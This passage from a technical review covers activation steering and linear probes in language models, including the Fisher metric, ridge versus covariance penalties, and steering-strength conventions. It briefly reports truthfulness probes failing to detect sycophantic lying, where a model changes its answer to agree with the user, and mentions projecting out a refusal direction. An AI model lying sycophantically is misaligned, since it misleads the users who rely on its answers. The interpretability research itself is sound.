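| Fixed J | The linear approximation becomes outdated as h moves |

Wang and colleagues justify keeping 50 eigenvectors on the grounds that these account for nearly all of the sum of the eigenvalues. But the solution divides by the eigenvalues, so it would give more weight to the directions that are dropped, in which a given displacement changes the prediction least. The ridge αI is less of a problem than in dual steering, where α was a constant. Here α scales with G, so the solution remains valid under the rotations and uniform scaling that an RMSNorm model allows. Keeping J fixed was more accurate than re-estimating it at every step and took about 30 times less compute. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to noise in the repeated estimates.

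The step they apply also differs from the solution. When G is badly conditioned, the solution may barely change the probe's reading, so they fix the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. Only the part of the step orthogonal to q comes from the solution. In the larger models, the solutions had median cosines with q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the applied steps typically point further away from q than the solutions do.

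### Measurements of the metric in trained models

Wang and colleagues measured G in GPT-2 Small (width 768) and in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B (both width 4,096). The effective rank in the table is the exponential of the entropy of G's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one. It ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to the width, when all are equal. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. All values are medians over contexts.

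| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Share of width | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 95 million |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 71 million |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 50 million |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 49 million |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% | 12,000 |
| | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% | 4,000 |
| | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 3,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 120,000 |
| | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% | 18,000 |
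| | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% | 2,900 |

The effective ranks of GPT-2 Small and the larger models are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues used all 768 eigenvalues for GPT-2 Small but only the 50 they had kept for the larger models, so the effective rank of the larger models could not have exceeded 1.2 per cent of their width.

In GPT-2 Small they also computed the relative error of approximating G by the closest multiple of the identity, the only kind of metric that gives the same angles as the Euclidean one. The error was above 97 per cent at every layer. It equals √(1 − r/d), where r is the participation ratio of G's eigenvalues and d is the width, so r was below about 6 per cent of the width.

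These figures describe G in the coordinates of the released weights and, like the eigenvalues of H, change if the coordinates change. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, therefore suggests whitening the hidden states before comparing layers or checkpoints. Where G is invertible, some choice of coordinates makes it the identity in a given context. Reparameterizing an RMSNorm model's weights can't do this, because the rotations and uniform scaling it allows preserve the ratios between eigenvalues.

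Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested whether the eigenvectors of G predict a model's response. They concatenated the vectors at all positions, so that G also covers displacements at earlier tokens. At almost every layer, displacements along the leading eigenvectors changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than orthogonal displacements of the same Euclidean length, and the gap typically widened towards the output. The effective rank, measured by the participation ratio, grew gradually with depth but stayed far below the width.

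In a direct test, the quadratic formula predicted the KL divergence from the original prediction well for displacements of moderate size. It was much worse at predicting the change in loss on the actual next token, because that change depends mainly on a first-order term that G leaves out. G therefore measures how much a displacement changes the prediction, but not whether it improves the prediction.

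In *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, Kerce (2026) measured H at intermediate layers and found that its effective rank was 8 out of 516 dimensions in standard transformers. Splitting the residual stream into separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22, while training every layer to predict tokens directly helped less. Kerce also found that steering worked better at layers where the primal and dual versions of a concept's direction had a higher cosine, with a threshold near 0.3. This cosine depends on the coordinates because it compares a displacement with a covector.

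The formula for H contains no Jacobian. At an intermediate layer, H describes the prediction one would get by multiplying that layer's vector directly with the unembedding vectors, while G describes the whole model's prediction. When Wang and colleagues steered with H instead of G, unrelated predictions changed more, by median factors of 1.35 to 2.72 across the layers of GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 across those of Qwen3-8B. The Qwen figures come from only 12 to 22 cases per layer, and the difference in Llama-3-8B was not significant. At the early and middle layers of both larger models, the direction computed with H had a cosine of about 0.95 with q, so it was almost the Euclidean direction.

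### Steering earlier layers with FishBack

Wang and colleagues named their steering method FishBack and tested it on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". They took contexts from C4 in which the model's three most likely next tokens were all verbs from the concept's list, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then used each method to steer the target forms' share of the listed verbs' total probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared two methods only where both reached the same share in the same context. They measured side effects with the off-target KL divergence, which is computed on the probabilities of all tokens outside the concept's list, rescaled to sum to one.

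The table gives each method's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, as a median over cases. The columns for the larger models cover only the early and middle layers.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (mean difference) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (probes on attention heads) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
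| ReFT (trained direction) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative about the metric because it removes only the correction from G and still updates the direction at every step. CAA and ActAdd differ from FishBack in more than the metric. They add one fixed vector in every context, whereas FishBack computes a new direction for each context and updates it at every step, which could help even with a Euclidean metric.

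At the deepest layers tested in the larger models, the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer significant. Counting all the comparisons for each concept, FishBack was significantly better in 1 of 18 at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, compared with 10 of 18 and 18 of 18 at the middle layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lower condition numbers at those layers, which limit how much a correction can gain. But Llama's condition number is almost the same at layer 16 as at layer 24. The limit is also very loose, at about a quarter of the condition number, so a correction at Qwen's deepest tested layer could still improve on the Euclidean direction by a factor of more than 700.

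How q aligns with the eigenvectors of G may explain more. At the deepest layers, the rank correlation between a measure of this alignment and the gain in each case was 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. In GPT-2 Small, however, all 18 comparisons were significant at the deepest layer, and the correlation was −0.41.

Comparing only the targets that both methods reached leaves out many failures. ActAdd reached 13 per cent of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its ratio there covers only the few cases in which it worked. In Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68 to 75 per cent of targets and the Euclidean version 23 to 36 per cent, so the comparison does not measure side effects in the cases that FishBack failed to steer.

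The off-target divergence also misses an important kind of side effect, which is unintended shifts in probability among the concept's own tokens. Wang and colleagues justify the measure by stating that these tokens carry little of the probability in their contexts, but their selection rule guarantees that the tokens carry at least 0.7, so the divergence covers 0.3 or less. For example, if steering "maintain" towards "maintains" also moved probability to "operates", the measure would not detect it.

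Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough, because the Euclidean direction can never do better than G under the quadratic formula. That proof covers the total change in the prediction, and it extends to off-target changes only if the distributions are concept-factorizable. This assumption, which the theorem on dual steering also makes, is more plausible for verb endings than for most concepts. Truthfulness and refusal, two common targets of steering, have no list of single-token pairs and are expressed over whole sentences.

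### Effects on later tokens

G measures the effect on one next token. A displacement at an earlier layer can also affect the tokens after that, because later positions read keys and values computed from the displaced vector. Moving h in a direction that has length zero under G may therefore still change later tokens. For a given continuation, the sum of these effects is Σ JₛᵀHₛJₛ, where s runs over the current and later positions, Jₛ is the Jacobian from h to the final hidden state at s, and Hₛ is the Fisher metric at that state. Averaged over continuations that the model generates, this sum is the Fisher metric for the whole continuation.

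*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* takes an average of this kind, but only at the final hidden state, where no Jacobian is needed. Its method, MISVO, adds a separate vector uₜ at each position t of the response and adjusts these vectors to raise a reward score. The penalty on the vectors is ½ Σ uₜᵀF̄ₜuₜ, where F̄ₜ is the Fisher metric at position t averaged over 16 or 32 responses from the unsteered model. This penalty ignores how steering one token changes which texts follow. The paper proves that the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, so the guarantee covers only small interventions.

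In a test on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the researchers added up the KL divergences over all tokens in the unsteered model's responses.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the divergence. The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is less clear, because that penalty kept the model so close to its original behaviour that a weaker Euclidean penalty might have done better. MISVO had the highest or joint highest mean reward in six of the seven combinations of model and task.

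### Large steps and surfaces fitted to hidden states

Like H, G becomes less reliable as a displacement grows, but the direction it gives seems to stay accurate over larger displacements than its estimate of the KL divergence does. In synthetic models small enough to find the best direction exactly, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times larger than the range in which they could guarantee the quadratic formula, and the computed directions still had median cosines of at least 0.997 with the best ones. Zhang notes that measuring a long move requires adding up the lengths of small steps along a path. The length of a straight path is an upper bound on the Fisher–Rao distance between the predictions at its endpoints.

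Even with updates at every step, G does not show whether the model would ever produce the new hidden state from real text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues) addresses this by fitting a manifold, a smooth curved surface, to the hidden states a model produces, and another to its output distributions. Suppose the hidden states for the twelve months lie on a circle. Steering in a straight line from January to July passes through the middle of the circle, where no month lies, while steering along the circle passes through the months in between.

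Wurgaft and colleagues tested language models on reasoning tasks with cyclic or sequential structure and on tasks in which the model learns a graph from its context. Steering along the surface of hidden states produced outputs that followed the surface of natural outputs, whereas steering in a straight line produced unnatural ones. They also searched for interventions whose outputs followed the surface of natural outputs, and the resulting hidden states followed the curve of the hidden-state surface.

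A fitted surface depends on the texts and the fitting method, whereas G depends only on the model and a context. If the fit minimises squared Euclidean distances, it also assumes the Euclidean inner product. One can combine the two approaches by using G to measure lengths along a fitted surface. Those lengths reflect changes in the model's predictions, although the surface itself still depends on the fit.

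## Fitting a probe without an unstated inner product

Applying a probe doesn't require an inner product, but fitting a probe can introduce the Euclidean inner product, as fitting a surface can. This happens whenever the fitting procedure measures the readout's length or uses it to choose between readouts that classify the training texts equally well.

### What a ridge penalty adds

Take n hidden states hᵢ from one reading point, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. A logistic probe gives each state the score sᵢ = βᵀhᵢ + b and minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)). Now replace every h by Bh, where B is invertible. (At the final hidden state, B is A⁻ᵀ.) A readout β′ on the new states gives the scores

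β′ᵀBh + b = (Bᵀβ′)ᵀh + b,

which are the scores that β = Bᵀβ′ gives on the old states. Both versions of the data therefore offer the same set of possible scores. If the loss has a unique minimum at β, the new minimum is at β′ = B⁻ᵀβ, and every prediction stays the same. The fit is equivariant.

A ridge penalty adds α‖β‖² to the loss. In the new coordinates the penalty is

αβ′ᵀβ′ = α(B⁻ᵀβ)ᵀ(B⁻ᵀβ) = αβᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹β.

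Refitting after the change is therefore equivalent to keeping the old coordinates and replacing the identity in the penalty with (BᵀB)⁻¹. This matrix equals the identity only if B is a rotation, which is why Yao and colleagues conclude that ridge fits are equivariant only under maps that preserve distances. Multiplying all hidden states by s divides the effective α by s², so a researcher can also undo uniform scaling by tuning α on held-out data.

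A small example shows the effect on predictions. A quarter of the training states lie at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The property holds for 80 per cent of the states at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for 20 per cent of those at the other two points. By symmetry b = 0, and the loss splits into one part per coordinate. With α = 0.1, each weight solves σ(β) = 0.8 − 0.4β. If B triples the second coordinate, the second weight solves σ(β) = 0.8 − (0.4/9)β once converted back to the original coordinates. The table gives all weights in the original coordinates and the probability that each probe assigns to a new state at (2, −1).

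| Fit | Weights, original | Weights, refitted after B | Probability, original | Probability, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1.39, 1.39) | (1.39, 1.39) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ridge, α = 0.1 | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.46, 1.10) | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Covariance penalty, α = 0.2 | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.46, 0.46) | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Ridge turns the readout from 45 to 67 degrees and reverses the classification of the new state. (The last row anticipates a penalty described below.)

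How much the choice of inner product matters depends on where in the model the activations are taken from. At the final hidden state of an untied model, two ordinary transformers with the same predictions can give different ridge probes. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, a ridge probe with a tuned α is unaffected by any change that new weights can produce while keeping the model's predictions the same.

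### Fits that contain a penalty nobody wrote down

Setting α to zero doesn't always remove the metric. Any d + 1 affinely independent hidden states are linearly separable whatever their labels, so at a width of 4,096 a probe can usually fit 4,097 examples with random labels. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that labelled hidden states from language models are often nearly separable. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling a separating readout always lowers it. Gradient descent then turns towards the maximum-margin readout, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). This readout has the smallest ‖β‖² among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. As α goes to zero, a ridge probe approaches the same direction.

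With one positive example at (2, 1) and one negative at (−2, −1), the maximum-margin readout points along (2, 1). Tripling the second coordinate and refitting gives a readout along (2, 3), which is (2, 9) in the old coordinates. Both readouts classify the training examples correctly, but the first puts a new state at (1, −1) in the positive class and the second puts it in the negative class.

Holstege and colleagues show what this preference favours by rewriting the length of β in terms of the principal components of the hidden states:

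‖β‖² = Σ vₖ²/sₖ,

where sₖ is the variance along component k and vₖ² is the variance that this component contributes to the probe's scores. A component with a hundred times the variance can make the same contribution at a hundredth of the cost. Ridge and maximum-margin probes therefore lean towards whatever varies most in the chosen coordinates.

Early stopping has a similar effect even when a unique minimum exists. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β, a step of size η changes β by −ηg. A step of the same size in the new coordinates, converted back to the old ones, changes β by −ηBᵀBg. Both runs end at the same probe if they converge, but they follow different paths, so a probe stopped early depends on the coordinates. After a single step from zero with balanced classes, β is a multiple of the mean difference δ, which is a displacement. The Adam optimiser rescales the step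 separately for each coordinate, so it isn't equivariant even under rotations.

The lasso penalises Σ|βᵢ| to make most weights zero, so the fitted probe depends on the choice of axes. A 45-degree rotation turns the readout (1, 1) into (√2, 0) and lowers its penalty from 2 to 1.41. Only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserves the penalty for every readout. If a lasso probe on the residual stream produces a list of "the neurons that encode sentiment", that list therefore depends on axes that a rotation of the model's weights can change.

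Researchers often standardise hidden states before fitting a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *RAPTOR* does this so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the tuning of the ridge penalty. Standardising removes the effect of rescaling single coordinates, but Holstege and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the correlations between them. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Standardising doesn't rescale them, so the ridge penalty is the same for readouts along (1, 1) and (1, −1). After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates have variances 1.9 and 0.1, and the ridge penalty on the standardised states is 19 times as large for the first readout as for the second. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, standardising therefore makes a ridge probe depend on rotations that wouldn't otherwise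 affect it.

The means and standard deviations are also part of the fitted readout, so *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) keeps the base model's values when it applies the base model's probe to a distilled model. It also divides both models' hidden states by those standard deviations before measuring the angle between the two models' directions, so the reported rotation is an angle in the inner product defined by that scaling.

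Keeping only the leading principal components before fitting is a harsher version of ridge, because it sets the readout's weight on every other component to zero. As in SVCCA, this step makes the result depend on the coordinates, even if the final fit has no penalty.

### The same term in Fisher calculations

The αI that Park and colleagues add before inverting the Fisher metric H is also a ridge penalty, this time on a displacement. Solving (H + αI)v = β minimises

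½vᵀHv + ½α‖v‖² − βᵀv,

so v has to be short in the Euclidean sense as well as gentle on the prediction. Where H is large, the extra term hardly matters. Where H is close to zero, it determines nearly everything. Take H with 0.2 and 0 on its diagonal, β = (1, 1) and α = 0.005. The solution is v = (4.9, 200). If one multiplies the second coordinate of every hidden state by 10, solves again and converts back, the result is (4.9, 2).

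One remedy is to replace αI with α Cov(γ), where Cov(γ) is the covariance used for whitening. This covariance transforms the same way as H, so the dual steering path no longer depends on the coordinates, although it does depend on the decision to weight all tokens equally.

### Penalties and probes built from the covariance

The penalty αβᵀΣβ, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, has the same strength in all coordinates. Σ becomes BΣBᵀ and β becomes B⁻ᵀβ, so

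β′ᵀΣ′β′ = βᵀB⁻¹BΣBᵀB⁻ᵀβ = βᵀΣβ.

This number is the variance of the probe's scores. The penalty discourages extreme scores instead of long readouts, and is equivalent to ridge on whitened hidden states. Holstege and colleagues show that, on separable data, whitening selects the readout with the smallest mean squared score among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Whitening therefore doesn't reward pushing easy examples further from the boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) tested a penalty on squared logits with features from an image classifier. Accuracy rose sharply once the penalty was above zero, then stayed nearly level over a range of strengths, so the exact value of α may matter little.

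Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, needs no iterative training. It uses

β = Σ_W⁻¹δ,

where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes and δ is the difference between their means. The new readout is (BΣ_WBᵀ)⁻¹Bδ = B⁻ᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ, so this fit is equivariant too. It has a definite answer even on separable data, provided that Σ_W is invertible. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, restate Fisher's classical result that this readout maximises the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference between the classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other classifier does better.

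A mean-difference probe uses δ itself as the readout. When h becomes Bh, δ becomes Bδ, but the score δᵀh becomes δᵀBᵀBh, so predictions depend on the coordinates. Correlated noise can also make the probe much worse than LDA. If δ = (1, 0) and both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 within each class, the readout δ has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. LDA uses a multiple of (1, −0.9), which subtracts most of the shared noise and raises the ratio to 2.29. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For Gaussian scores with signal-to-noise ratio s, it equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.95 for LDA. However, the mean difference requires only two averages, so a researcher can compute it from a few dozen examples.

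Penalised logistic probes connect these two methods. When α is very large, β is so small that only the first-order term of the loss matters. With balanced classes, a ridge probe then points along δ, and a probe with the covariance penalty points along Σ⁻¹δ, the LDA direction. Tuning α can change a probe's direction under either penalty, but it doesn't determine which penalty to use.

| Fit | Changes that leave its classifications the same |
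|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a unique optimum; covariance penalty; LDA | Any invertible linear map |
| Ridge; maximum margin; mean difference as a readout; principal components first | Rotations and uniform scaling |
| Standardising, then ridge | Reordering and rescaling of single coordinates |
| Lasso | Reordering, sign flips and uniform scaling |

The covariance methods require an invertible covariance matrix, and the penalised methods require a newly tuned α after scaling.

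### How many examples the covariance needs

At a width of 4,096, Σ has 8.4 million free entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions its estimate has no inverse. Even with more examples, estimation error weakens LDA. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, by a standard result, using an estimated Σ_W multiplies LDA's signal-to-noise ratio by about √(1 − d/n), even if δ is exactly right. The factor is 0.95 with 40,960 examples, 0.71 with 8,192 and 0.43 with 5,000. The 2.29-to-1 advantage in the example above would disappear at 5,000 examples.

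Holstege and colleagues saw this failure in simulations, where whitening with the plain sample covariance performed poorly when the number of noise dimensions was close to the number of examples. Whitening then inflates directions that hardly vary, and the probe uses them to fit the labels. They therefore use an estimator that keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance and adjusts its eigenvalues. Like other shrinkage estimators, it restores some of the dependence on coordinates that whitening removes. On their image benchmarks, the estimator's advantage over plain whitening was not statistically significant.

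With fewer examples than dimensions, full equivariance is undesirable. For any two new states outside the span of the training states, some invertible map B moves one onto the other and leaves every training state in place. A fully equivariant procedure that uses only the training states must therefore give nearly every new text the same score. Kornblith and colleagues criticised fully invariant similarity measures for a similar problem. A useful probe then needs more hidden states or a chosen inner product.

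Estimating Σ requires no labels, so more hidden states are often easy to get. With 100,000 unlabelled positions at a width of 4,096, the factor above is 0.98. Fitting a probe using these unlabelled states takes five steps.

1. Save the hidden states of the labelled examples, and of at least ten times d unlabelled positions from similar text.
2. Compute Σ from the unlabelled states in 64-bit precision, and multiply every centred labelled state by Σ^(−1/2).
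3. Fit a logistic probe u with a ridge penalty to the whitened states, run the optimiser until it converges, and choose α on held-out data.
4. Convert the result back with β = Σ^(−1/2)u.
5. Repeat the fit after a random change of coordinates, and confirm that the scores on test texts agree.

If the covariance of general text differs from the covariance within the classes of interest, the result is still independent of the coordinates, but it may be less accurate than LDA with a well-estimated Σ_W.

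### Comparisons on trained models

Marks and Tegmark popularised the mean difference as a probe in their 2023 study of how language models represent true and false statements. They called it a mass-mean probe, and used δ alone for transfer to new datasets and Σ⁻¹δ for test statements from the training distribution. The uncorrected mean difference can transfer very well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined their transfer results. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, had accuracies of 0.96 in Llama-2-13B and 0.99 in Llama-2-70B. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.50, which is chance.

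Later work used more varied data and chose a different probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared mean-difference, logistic and LDA probes on Llama-3.3-70B and selected logistic regression for its performance across domains. Its AUROC was above 0.95 within a domain. However, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The same kind of probe performed well again when trained on all domains together, which suggests that the choice of training texts was the main obstacle.

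In their paper on comparing probes, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte asked what predicts such transfer. They computed the correlation between the scores that a probe from one dataset and a reference probe fitted to the target dataset gave to target texts. The table gives R², the share of variance in transfer AUROC explained by a linear fit on each similarity measure.

| Model and task | Correlation of scores | Euclidean cosine |
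|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The high values in the middle column are partly expected, because the reference is nearly the best readout for the target, and the paper proves that for Gaussian scores both the correlation and the AUROC are S-shaped functions of the same signal-to-noise ratio. Computing the correlation also requires labelled target data, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly. The low values for the Euclidean cosine are more informative, since researchers often take a small cosine between probes as evidence that the probes detect different things. Replacing the reference with a mean-difference probe lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79, as one would expect if δ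 often differs appreciably from the best readout.

Whitening helps most when a misleading feature has high variance. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. For the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. On MultiNLI, where the misleading cue is a negation word in a sentence, whitening made no significant difference. They used image classifiers and BERT-type text encoders, so the size of the gain may not carry over to generative language models.

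The best evidence in favour of ridge comes from Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted linear regressions for people's year of birth to 8,000 hidden states from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. For a target f and a principal component with variance s, the fitted weight is

cov(h, f) / (s + α/n),

where cov(h, f) is the sample covariance between that component and the target, and here α multiplies ‖β‖² in a loss summed over examples. Without a penalty, a chance covariance along a component with tiny variance gets a huge weight. On held-out people, the mean squared error was 0.38 without a penalty and 0.28 with ridge. They also replaced one person's component along each readout with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 for the unpenalised readout, the same as with no replacement at all, and 7.1 for ridge. A direction trained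 specifically for this test reached 6.4.

Much of the held-out gap comes from having too few training examples. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the people in the training set to 0.38 on the others. With 6,400 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, the textbook formula for least squares predicts that the error will grow by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n)², or about 7.7, to 0.39. Under the same formula, the error with unlimited data would be 0.14, half that of the ridge probe.

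Their second experiment used a small transformer for which they listed every possible input, so sampling noise cannot explain the result. The unpenalised readout decoded the target almost perfectly, but interventions along it had virtually no effect. However, both interventions use the Euclidean inner product to turn the readout into a displacement, so they test that conversion along with the probe. Ridge also does not simply follow the largest variance. The best ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.8 and had little weight on the first principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times as large. A probe restricted to the few leading components could therefore have missed it.

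## Adding and removing directions in hidden states

Emneby and colleagues moved hidden states along a probe's readout, which is one of several steps where an intervention can bring in an inner product. In the table, h is a hidden state at any reading point, δ and u are displacements, and β is a readout.

| Operation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Add a multiple of a mean difference δ | No inner product |
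| Add a probe's weights β | An inner product, to turn β into a displacement |
| Rescale a displacement to length 1, or to another vector's length | A rule for lengths |
| Quote a strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length | A rule for lengths, up to overall scale |
| Project a direction u out | An inner product, up to overall scale |
| Subtract u by an amount that a separate readout β determines | No inner product |

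If a change of coordinates B maps every hidden state h to Bh, it also maps a mean difference δ to Bδ. Adding t times this difference gives Bh + tBδ = B(h + tδ), so the later layers, once adjusted for the new coordinates, produce the same output as in the original coordinates. The strength t is a multiple of the measured difference, so it needs no unit of length.

Normalising displacements makes the effect of steering depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a researcher rescales the displacements for two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 3), to length 1 and adds each at strength 2. In an equivalent version of the model that stores the second coordinate at three times the size, the second displacement becomes (0, 9), which normalising also shortens to (0, 1). Adding it at strength 2 now moves the model only a third as far as before, while steering along the first concept is unchanged. This can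 change a ranking of concepts by how easily they steer the model.

### One projection under two inner products

Projecting out a direction u, also called directional ablation, replaces h with

h − (uᵀMh / uᵀMu) u.

In the three-token model, take h = (2, 1) and u = (1, 0). The Euclidean projection subtracts 2u from h. The whitened inner product on hidden states has the matrix M = Σ = Cov(γ), which is one third of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gives uᵀMh = 5/3 and uᵀMu = 2/3, so the whitened projection subtracts 2.5u.

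| | Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Euclidean projection | (0, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Whitened projection | (−0.5, 1) | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Moving along u raises token 1's logit and lowers token 3's. The whitened projection makes these two tokens equally likely, whereas the Euclidean projection leaves token 1 about 2.7 times as likely as token 3. A researcher could report either result as the model's behaviour "without u".

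Both projections subtract a multiple of the same displacement u, but they use different readouts Mu to measure how much of u is present. The readout is (1, 0) in the Euclidean case and proportional to (2, 1) in the whitened case. Someone who already has a suitable readout β can instead subtract (βᵀh / βᵀu)u, which is the same edit in all coordinates.

Yao and colleagues point to Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal, which uses one mean difference in two ways, adding it at its raw length and projecting it out. Both interventions work, but only the projection depends on an inner product. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the Euclidean projection at least gives the same result for every equivalent version of the model that changing the weights can produce.

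### How three steering methods measure strength

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA), average the difference in the residual stream over many pairs of answers, where one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. Within a layer, CAA vectors for different behaviours have the same length, but this length varies between layers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduce activation addition (ActAdd). They subtract the vector for one prompt, such as "Hate", from the vector for another, such as "Love", and multiply the raw difference by a coefficient. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), steer the outputs of selected attention heads. They scale each direction to length 1, then multiply it by the standard deviation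 of the head's activations along that direction.

| | CAA | ActAdd | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strength of 1 means | The common length for all behaviours at that layer | The raw difference between those two prompts | One standard deviation along the direction, in each chosen head |
| Typical strengths | −2 to 2 | Below 15 | 15 to 20 |
| Where the vector goes | Every position after the user's prompt | The first positions of the prompt | 48 heads, at every generated token |

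ActAdd's convention is the only one of the three that doesn't use an inner product. Its drawback is that each pair of prompts sets its own unit, so a coefficient of 5 can produce displacements of very different sizes for different pairs.

ITI's convention depends on the choice of coordinates even though it counts standard deviations, because it measures them along a Euclidean unit vector. Yao and colleagues show that the construction is unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling. However, new weights can apply any invertible matrix to the outputs of an attention head, just as to its values. For example, if a head's activations have the identity as their covariance and the direction is δ = (1, 1), one standard deviation is a shift of (0.71, 0.71). If the head stores its second coordinate at three times the size and the output matrix undoes this, ITI's recipe gives a shift equal to (0.91,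 0.91) in the old coordinates, so the same strength moves the same model 28 per cent further. Dividing δ by √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is here the covariance of the activations, would avoid the problem.

These conventions make several comparisons between papers unreliable.

- **Coefficients.** Panickssery and colleagues kept to small multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) used CAA vectors on Llama 3 at strengths up to ±10, beyond which the model produced gibberish. This does not show that Llama 3 tolerates stronger steering than Llama 2, because the units can differ.
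- **Best layers.** The residual stream generally grows with depth, so a vector of length 4 is a large push where hidden states have length 10 and a small one where they have length 40. Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer with one constant multiplier, and acknowledge that this could have skewed the result.
- **Kinds of direction.** Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction. The mean difference raised their combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent, and the probe's weights raised it to 34.8. But the KL divergence from the unsteered model was 0.27 for the mean difference and 0.06 for the probe. The mean difference also disturbed the model more, so these figures don't show which direction is better at equal cost.

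Li and colleagues describe steering along the probe's weights as one step of gradient descent on the head's activation. A gradient is a covector, so adding it to the activation also relies on the Euclidean inner product. Their results with random directions show that Euclidean strength poorly predicts the effect of steering. At a strength of 20, steering along a random direction gave a KL divergence of 0.02, less than a tenth of what the mean difference gave at the same strength.

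Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, proposes reporting the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Rotation or uniform scaling doesn't change this ratio. Neither does the separate rescaling of each layer that Mazaheri described, because each layer's factor cancels. But the ratio treats all directions alike, so two vectors with the same ratio can change the predictions by very different amounts.

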